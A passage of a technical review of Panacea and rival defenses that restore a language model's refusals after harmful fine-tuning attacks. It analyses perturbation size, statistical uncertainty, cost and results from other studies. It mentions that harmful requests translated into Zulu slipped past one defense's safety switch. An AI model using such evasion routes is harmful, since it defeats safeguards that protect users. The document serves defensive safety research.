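Besides BeaverTails, Wang and colleagues tested on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, and ran an attack with harmful examples from a different source. The second test is more demanding because Panacea has to counteract training on data unlike the harmful dataset it uses to compute the perturbation. A real customer's harmful examples would also come from outside the defender's own collection.

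At $p = 0.1$, this attack raised the undefended model's harmful score to 84.81, compared with 41.73 with Panacea. Panacea removed about 51 percent of the harmful answers, close to the 56 percent in the standard setup, so the perturbation seems to work against harmful training in general and not just against BeaverTails examples. But this attack is much stronger, and the repaired model still complies with about four harmful requests in ten, nearly as many as the undefended model in the standard setup. The 20.1 is therefore not a reliable estimate of what Panacea would achieve against an unknown customer.

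### The length of the perturbation

The constant $\rho$, which fixes how far Panacea moves the weights, has a large effect on both metrics. With Llama2-7B and GSM8K at $p = 0.1$, the results were:

| $\rho$ | Harmful score | Fine-tuning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.8 | 16.2 |
| 0.1 | 43.8 | 16.3 |
| 0.5 | 34.9 | 18.0 |
| 1 (default) | 20.1 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 6.0 |

In the table, the harmful score falls more and more slowly as $\rho$ rises from 0.5 to 5, although Wang and colleagues call the relation linear overall. The score drops by about 30 points per unit of $\rho$ between 0.5 and 1, 13 points between 1 and 2, and little more than 1 point between 2 and 5. Accuracy holds up to $\rho = 1$ and then declines, so beyond some point the provider gives up a lot of performance for very little added safety.

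Panacea compares better with Vaccine when its perturbation is larger ($\rho = 2$) than it does in the main comparison. Both methods then have an accuracy of 13.5 percent in this setup, and a provider willing to accept that accuracy would get a harmful score of 7.2 with Panacea, compared with 25.4 with Vaccine.

In a related test, Wang and colleagues computed the perturbation at the default length and multiplied it by a constant before adding it. A factor of 1.5 lowered the harmful score to 12.9 with no loss of accuracy compared with the default, so the default is not the best setting even in their most-used experiment. A factor of 5 cut accuracy to 6.3 percent, almost the same as the 6.0 percent from training with $\rho = 5$ throughout.

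If multiplying the finished perturbation by a factor has about the same effect as training with a different $\rho$, a provider can train once, try several factors and keep the best one. A factor chosen on the test requests would look better than it is, so the provider would need to choose it on separate validation data, as Wang and colleagues recommend for $\lambda$, the weight of the harmful-loss term.

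### Which differences are large enough to trust

Wang and colleagues report no error bars and no repeated runs with different random seeds. Part of the uncertainty can still be estimated from the number of test questions. If a model gives a certain kind of answer to a proportion $P$ of $n$ questions, the standard error of that proportion is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{n}}$$

A harmful score of 34.8 on 1,000 requests has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 0.5-point difference between Panacea and Antidote at $p = 0.2$ is five answers in a thousand, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The differences between Panacea and the undefended baseline, 25.7 points on GSM8K and 27.1 on Gemma2-9B, are far too large to come from the choice of test questions.

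Most of the accuracy results are much closer. At $p = 0.1$, Panacea leads the undefended model on GSM8K by 0.5 points, or five problems out of 1,000. On clean data, it trails by 1.4 points, or 14 problems. Neither difference is clearly distinct from zero, because the standard error for an accuracy near 16 percent is about 1.2 points. Panacea's accuracy also rises from 15.0 percent on clean data to 17.0 percent at $p = 0.15$, even though mathematics makes up a smaller share of the training data. Chance is a simpler explanation for this rise than any benefit from harmful examples. The evidence supports the claim that Panacea roughly preserves accuracy on GSM8K, but not that it improves it.

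The AlpacaEval result is even weaker. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared each of the model's answers with one from a reference model, and the accuracy is the share of comparisons the tested model won. Adding the perturbation raised the accuracy from 44.23 to 48.08 percent, which Wang and colleagues present as an improvement in performance. The test has only about 105 instructions, so the gain of 3.85 points amounts to about four more wins, and each percentage has a standard error of nearly 5 points.

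These estimates leave out the variation between training runs. Another random seed would change the order of the data, the path of the weights and, in Panacea's case, the batch of harmful examples that determines the final perturbation. Nobody can tell from a single run how much that batch matters. Five more Panacea fine-tuning runs of the standard experiment would have taken only about two hours at the speed the authors report.

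The analysis of individual layers needs similar caution. The perturbation was largest in the early layers of Llama2-7B, the middle and final layers of Gemma2-9B, and the final layers of Qwen2-7B. The authors take this as a sign of which layers matter most for safety. But the perturbation is a rescaled gradient, so a large entry means that the harmful loss is sensitive to that weight, not necessarily that the weight is responsible for refusals. Under LoRA, the gradient for each of the two small matrices in a layer also depends on the current size of the other. A more direct test would add the perturbation only to the supposedly important layers and check whether the refusals return.

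### Time and memory

Panacea's extra gradients make each fine-tuning run about two and a half times as long. For Llama2-7B, Wang and colleagues measured these times and the peak use of graphics memory:

| Method | Safety training (hours) | Fine-tuning (hours) | Total for one customer (hours) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 34.90 |
| Vaccine | 1.12 | 0.17 | 1.29 | 44.42 |
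| RepNoise | 2.67 | 0.17 | 2.84 | 72.47 |
| Booster | 1.87 | 0.17 | 2.04 | 35.98 |
| Panacea | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 34.90 |

Panacea needs no more memory than the undefended baseline. It computes its gradients one after another, and with LoRA the perturbation covers only the small added matrices.

On time, Wang and colleagues conclude that Panacea is more efficient than the other defenses. The totals support this for a provider with a single customer, but such a provider would not have much of a business. For $n$ customers, the hours needed are

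$$T_{\text{Panacea}}(n)=0.58+0.42\,n,\qquad T_{\text{Vaccine}}(n)=1.12+0.17\,n$$

Panacea adds 0.25 hours for each customer, whereas Vaccine adds 0.54 hours once. Panacea adds slightly less time than Vaccine for two customers (0.50 hours), but more for three (0.75 hours) and any number above that. Booster adds less time than Panacea from the sixth customer on, and RepNoise from the ninth. For 1,000 customers, Panacea would take about 421 hours in total and Vaccine about 171.

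Wang and colleagues reply to the concern about time that a provider can apply Panacea directly to a model that is already aligned, whereas the alignment-stage methods require new safety training. This helps Panacea somewhat, because Vaccine then takes the full 1.12 hours, and its total time falls below Panacea's with the fifth customer instead of the third. The safety training in these experiments is tiny, with only 5,000 examples. Doubling the safety training of a commercial model would take far longer, and it could take a great many customers to make up the extra time.

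A result in the first version of the paper supports a faster alternative, which is ordinary fine-tuning followed by a single harmful gradient. Setting $\lambda = 0$, which amounts to the same thing, gave a harmful score of 22.2 and an accuracy of 17.1 percent, compared with 20.1 and 16.7 percent for full Panacea. The differences are small enough to be chance, and the provider would avoid nearly all of the extra 0.25 hours per customer. At $p = 0.1$ this simpler version also beats Vaccine on harmful score, accuracy and time. However, the result comes from one run in one setup, and the full method may do better on other tasks or models.

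### Limits that the authors state

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested Panacea only with LoRA, which they chose for efficient training. Full fine-tuning would change all of Llama2-7B's nearly seven billion weights instead of about 25 million. A perturbation of length 1 would not have the same effect when spread over so many more weights, so a provider would have to choose $\rho$ again. Panacea might also lose its memory advantage, because storing an entry for every weight would take about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry.

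They also acknowledge that they tested only small, openly available models. The largest has nine billion weights, and none is a commercial model of the kind that fine-tuning services sell. The benefit varied considerably even among three models of similar size, so it is hard to predict for a much larger one.

The third limit is that $\rho$ may need tuning for a new model or task. The rescaling test showed that the provider can adjust the perturbation after training, which makes tuning easier. The provider would still need a validation set for each customer's task to measure how much a longer perturbation lowers accuracy, and a set of harmful requests to measure how much safety it restores.

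## How Panacea fared in other researchers' tests

In 2026, two groups with rival defenses tested Panacea on newer models than those in the original paper. In both studies, Panacea usually made the fine-tuned model safer, but rarely as safe as the best alternatives did, and in a few settings it made the model more harmful. These results call for some caution because researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' comparisons with Vaccine and RepNoise, which they ran themselves.

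### A repair that is switched on only for suspicious requests

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, propose repairing just two layers of a fine-tuned model. To choose them, the provider multiplies the weights of one layer at a time by $1+a$ and then by $1-a$. Each time it counts how many harmless but alarming-sounding requests the model refuses, for instance ones containing the phrase "kill time". The layer's score is

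$$\kappa_l=\max_{a\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{c_l^{+}(a)-c_l^{-}(a)}{a}$$

where $c_l^{+}$ and $c_l^{-}$ are the numbers of refusals with layer $l$ strengthened and weakened. In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 13 has the highest score, +200. With $a = 0.1$, that would mean 20 more refusals when the layer is strong than when it is weak. The layer next to it, number 12, has the lowest score, −185, so strengthening it makes the model refuse less.

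After the customer's fine-tuning, the provider trains a small LoRA module on the highest- and lowest-scoring layers, using 100 harmful requests with safe answers. It then decides for each incoming request $x$ whether to use the module. It takes the activation $r(x)$ at the highest-scoring layer and compares it with the activations for $N$ known harmful requests $h_i$ and $N$ harmless ones $b_i$:

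$$S(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\cos\big(r(x),r(h_i)\big)-\cos\big(r(x),r(b_i)\big)\Big)$$

If $S(x)$ is above zero, the request looks more like the harmful examples, and the provider switches the module on. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers without any repair.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on SST2 at harmful ratios from 0 to 0.2. The average harmful score was 11.54 with no defense, 5.20 with Panacea, 1.50 with Antidote and 0.08 with SLDR. Panacea reduced harmful answers by about 55 percent, close to the 53 percent in the main experiment of the Panacea paper. Antidote did far better than in that experiment, where it roughly matched Panacea. Antidote also lowered accuracy more, to an average of 84.86 percent, compared with 89.29 for Panacea and 92.39 for the undefended model.

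They also varied the task and the model at $p = 0.1$:

| Setting | Harmful score, undefended | Panacea | Antidote | Accuracy, undefended | Panacea | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1, SST2 | 11.4 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 92.4 | 89.8 | 84.8 |
| Llama3.1, AGNEWS | 14.3 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 83.0 | 78.7 | 71.5 |
| Llama3.1, GSM8K | 12.3 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama3.1, AlpacaEval | 4.7 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
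| Llama3, SST2 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 92.8 | 91.4 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5, SST2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 94.6 | 94.5 | 93.2 |
| Mistral, SST2 | 49.4 | 37.9 | 7.1 | 95.2 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

On Llama3.1, a provider could reasonably prefer Panacea to Antidote for its accuracy. There is no such trade-off on Mistral, which lost the most safety in fine-tuning, because Antidote matched Panacea's accuracy with less than a fifth of its harmful score.

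Panacea's harmful score was higher than the undefended model's in two rows. On Llama3 the difference is about two answers in a thousand, well within chance. On AlpacaEval it is 3.4 points, about three standard errors if the test used 1,000 requests, so the choice of test requests is unlikely to explain it. The AlpacaEval run made 100 passes over the data instead of 20. The extra passes may have given Panacea's training more time to steepen the harmful loss, which could speed up harmful learning, but a single run can't establish this.

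Zhang and colleagues do not report which $\rho$ or $\lambda$ they used. A larger perturbation might have brought Panacea closer to Antidote on safety but lowered its accuracy. They also left Panacea out of their tests that used repeated runs, a second judge or harmful ratios above 0.2.

SLDR's accuracy averages 92.32 percent, almost the same as the undefended model's, because it sends ordinary task requests to the unrepaired model. On AGNEWS, accuracy was 84.3 percent with this switching and 72.7 percent with the module always on. A provider could in principle apply Panacea's perturbation selectively too, and could then use a larger $\rho$ because only suspicious requests would lose accuracy.

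The switch itself can be attacked. It separated harmful requests from news articles perfectly, but the two look very different. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write a harmful request that scores below the threshold. When they translated harmful requests into Zulu, SLDR's harmful score was 61.5, not far below the undefended model's 66.8.

### Large differences between repeated runs

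In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested Panacea against their own method, Buffer-and-Reinforce. It extends Security Vectors, the earlier defense with a removable harmful module. After removing that module, the provider merges in a second one trained to restore refusals.

Their standard test fine-tunes Llama3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. The provider's harmful examples and the customer's come from different collections. These are the harmful scores, averaged over three random seeds, with the spread between runs:

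| Method | Clean data | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 33.0 ± 1.0 | 75.2 ± 0.5 | 79.1 ± 0.1 | 80.7 ± 0.5 | 81.0 ± 0.2 |
| Security Vectors | 24.3 ± 0.3 | 22.1 ± 0.7 | 22.8 ± 0.7 | 25.3 ± 0.9 | 23.9 ± 1.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 20.0 ± 0.2 | 26.6 ± 0.8 | 31.7 ± 0.8 | 41.6 ± 1.5 | 53.2 ± 0.8 |
| Antidote | 22.2 ± 3.4 | 27.2 ± 1.7 | 45.4 ± 19.8 | 49.8 ± 20.1 | 58.1 ± 14.2 |
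| Panacea | 19.9 ± 2.4 | 36.2 ± 14.4 | 47.4 ± 18.1 | 52.5 ± 22.3 | 64.2 ± 12.6 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | 8.7 ± 1.0 | 8.1 ± 0.3 | 8.7 ± 0.3 | 8.2 ± 0.3 | 8.8 ± 1.2 |

At $p = 0.1$, Panacea removed 52 percent of the harmful answers, almost the same as the 51 percent the original paper reported when the customer's harmful examples came from another source. On clean data, Panacea's score was 19.9, about the same as Llama3-8B-Instruct's 19.2 before any fine-tuning, so Panacea seems to undo the damage from harmless training.

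Panacea reports only single runs, so the spread across runs is new information. At $p = 0.1$ the spread is 14.4 points for Panacea and 0.5 for the undefended model, so the variation comes from the defense, not the attack. Panacea computes its final perturbation from a single harmful batch, which may be the cause, but Antidote has no such step and varies just as much at higher values of $p$.

If the spread is a standard deviation, Panacea's average over three runs has a standard error of about 8 points. Chance could then easily explain why Panacea did 9 points worse than Antidote at $p = 0.1$, but not why it did 39 points better than the undefended model. Security Vectors' scores hardly varied and averaged much lower than Panacea's at every ratio above zero, and its accuracy was slightly higher.

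Panacea had mixed results in other experiments by Ham and colleagues. It lowered the harmful score from 72.2 to 25.9 on Qwen3-4B and from 59.1 to 32.0 on Gemma2-9B, but only from 79.4 to 73.4 when the task was SST2. With 1,500 and 2,000 customer examples, models treated with Panacea scored 81.9 and 88.3, higher than the undefended models at 77.0 and 79.3. With 2,500 examples, Panacea's score fell to 62.9. This uneven pattern more likely reflects differences between runs than an effect of dataset size.

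In the same study, Vaccine, Booster and RepNoise had harmful scores between 57 and 61, worse than Panacea's 41.0 in the corresponding run. This agrees with the Panacea paper's claim that its method outperforms alignment-stage defenses. However, the models with those three defenses solved only 27 to 40 percent of the GSM8K problems, so they may have been poorly trained to begin with.

### How well Ham and colleagues tuned Panacea

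Ham and colleagues tried three combinations of settings and chose $\rho = 1$ with $\lambda = 0.0001$. The combination with $\rho = 2$ gave a harmful score of 48.3 and an accuracy of 37.3 percent, both worse than with the other two. In Panacea's own experiments, however, raising $\rho$ from 1 to 2 made the model much safer. If a larger perturbation only does damage, a smaller one may well be better, but Ham and colleagues did not try any $\rho$ below 1.

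Their LoRA settings give a reason to think that 1 was too long. LoRA computes a layer's weights as

$$W=W_0+s\,BA$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix, $B$ and $A$ are the small trained matrices and $s$ is a fixed scaling factor. Small changes $\delta B$ and $\delta A$ to the trained matrices change the layer's weights by approximately

$$\delta W\approx s\,(\delta B\,A+B\,\delta A)$$

Wang and colleagues used $s = 4/32 = 0.125$, and Ham and colleagues used $s = 64/32 = 2$. For trained matrices of similar size, a perturbation of length 1 would therefore move the layer's weights 16 times as far in Ham and colleagues' study, so the strength of the repair can differ between the studies even at the same value of $\rho$.

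This calculation assumes that both groups applied the perturbation to the LoRA matrices, but their memory figures make that less certain. In the original paper, Panacea used no more memory than ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Ham and colleagues measured 75 gigabytes for Panacea and 39 for ordinary fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning took 4.6 times as long with Panacea, compared with about 2.5 times in the original paper. The two implementations may differ in more than their settings.

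### The same model with very different scores

Both rival studies fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, mostly SST2, with $p = 0.1$. The undefended model's harmful score was 5.4 in the SLDR study and 79.4 in *Jailbreak to Protect*. *Jailbreak to Protect* used a learning rate ten times as high and a larger LoRA factor, so its attack was probably much stronger, even though it made three passes over the data instead of 20. Panacea removed only 8 percent of the harm from that attack, and it had little to remove in the SLDR study.

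The studies also used different judges. Zhang and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a moderation model from Meta, while Ham and colleagues used the BeaverTails moderation model, as the Panacea paper did. Scores can vary widely with the evaluation. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026), which also used the BeaverTails model, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a harmful score of 55.3 before any fine-tuning, while Zhang and colleagues gave it 1.5, both on BeaverTails requests. A harmful score of 5 in one study may therefore describe a more dangerous model than a score of 50 in another, so only comparisons within a study are informative.

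Even those do not always carry over to other models. Entesari and Fazlyab retested Vaccine and Booster with three seeds on three models and three tasks, at $p = 0.5$. These are the harmful scores:

| Model | Task | Undefended | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | SST2 | 54.6 | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | AGNEWS | 54.5 | 68.0 | 67.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | GSM8K | 63.7 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
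| Qwen-3.5-9B | SST2 | 67.0 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | AGNEWS | 67.2 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | GSM8K | 68.1 | 68.7 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SST2 | 91.0 | 85.1 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AGNEWS | 91.5 | 85.1 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 89.4 | 84.3 | 90.8 |

On the smaller Qwen model, both defenses did worse than no defense on every task. On the larger Qwen model and on Llama, they mostly helped, and which one did better depended on the model and the task. The high harmful ratio doesn't explain the smaller model's bad results, since both defenses also did worse than no defense on that model on SST2 at $p = 0.05$.

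The study is an imperfect test of both methods. Entesari and Fazlyab took the defenses' settings from the original papers instead of tuning them for the new models. The ordinary safety training they gave the undefended models also raised Llama's harmful score from 55.3 to 78.6 before any attack. But Panacea's reputation rests partly on beating Vaccine and Booster, and these results make those wins weaker evidence of its quality.

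Testing defenses under a single evaluation procedure would remove some of these differences. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for many defenses. After fine-tuning on harmless data, several of them, including Lisa, barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not transfer between model families. The paper's list of representative methods includes Antidote and Safe LoRA but not Panacea.

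### Whether the perturbation reveals safety-critical layers

Wang and colleagues also present Panacea as a way to find the layers that matter for safety, since its perturbation was largest in different layers in each of their models. They think this further supports earlier work on safety in individual layers.

Zhang and colleagues compared Panacea's ranking of layers with their own on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers numbered from 0. Panacea's perturbation was largest in layers 11, 9, 8, 12 and 17. Zhang and colleagues' refusal scores were most extreme, in either direction, in layers 13, 12, 10, 8 and 15. The two lists share only layers 8 and 12. Two random sets of five layers would share at least two layers about one time in six. The top ten layers in each ranking have four in common, and chance alone would give about three on average.

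Every layer on both short lists lies between 8 and 17, so the two methods roughly agree on the middle of the model. An exact match would be surprising, because Panacea's ranking is based on the harmful loss and the other on refusals of harmless requests. Unlike the size of a perturbation, the refusal score also has a sign, which is opposite for the neighboring layers 12 and 13.

No one has shown that a repair depends on the layers either ranking picks out. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they trained their repair module on other layers instead of the two with the extreme scores. On Qwen2.5, the harmful score was 0.9 with the other layers and 0.2 with the original two. On Mistral, where the attack had raised the score to 49.4, it was 0.2 with the other layers and 0.1 with the original two.
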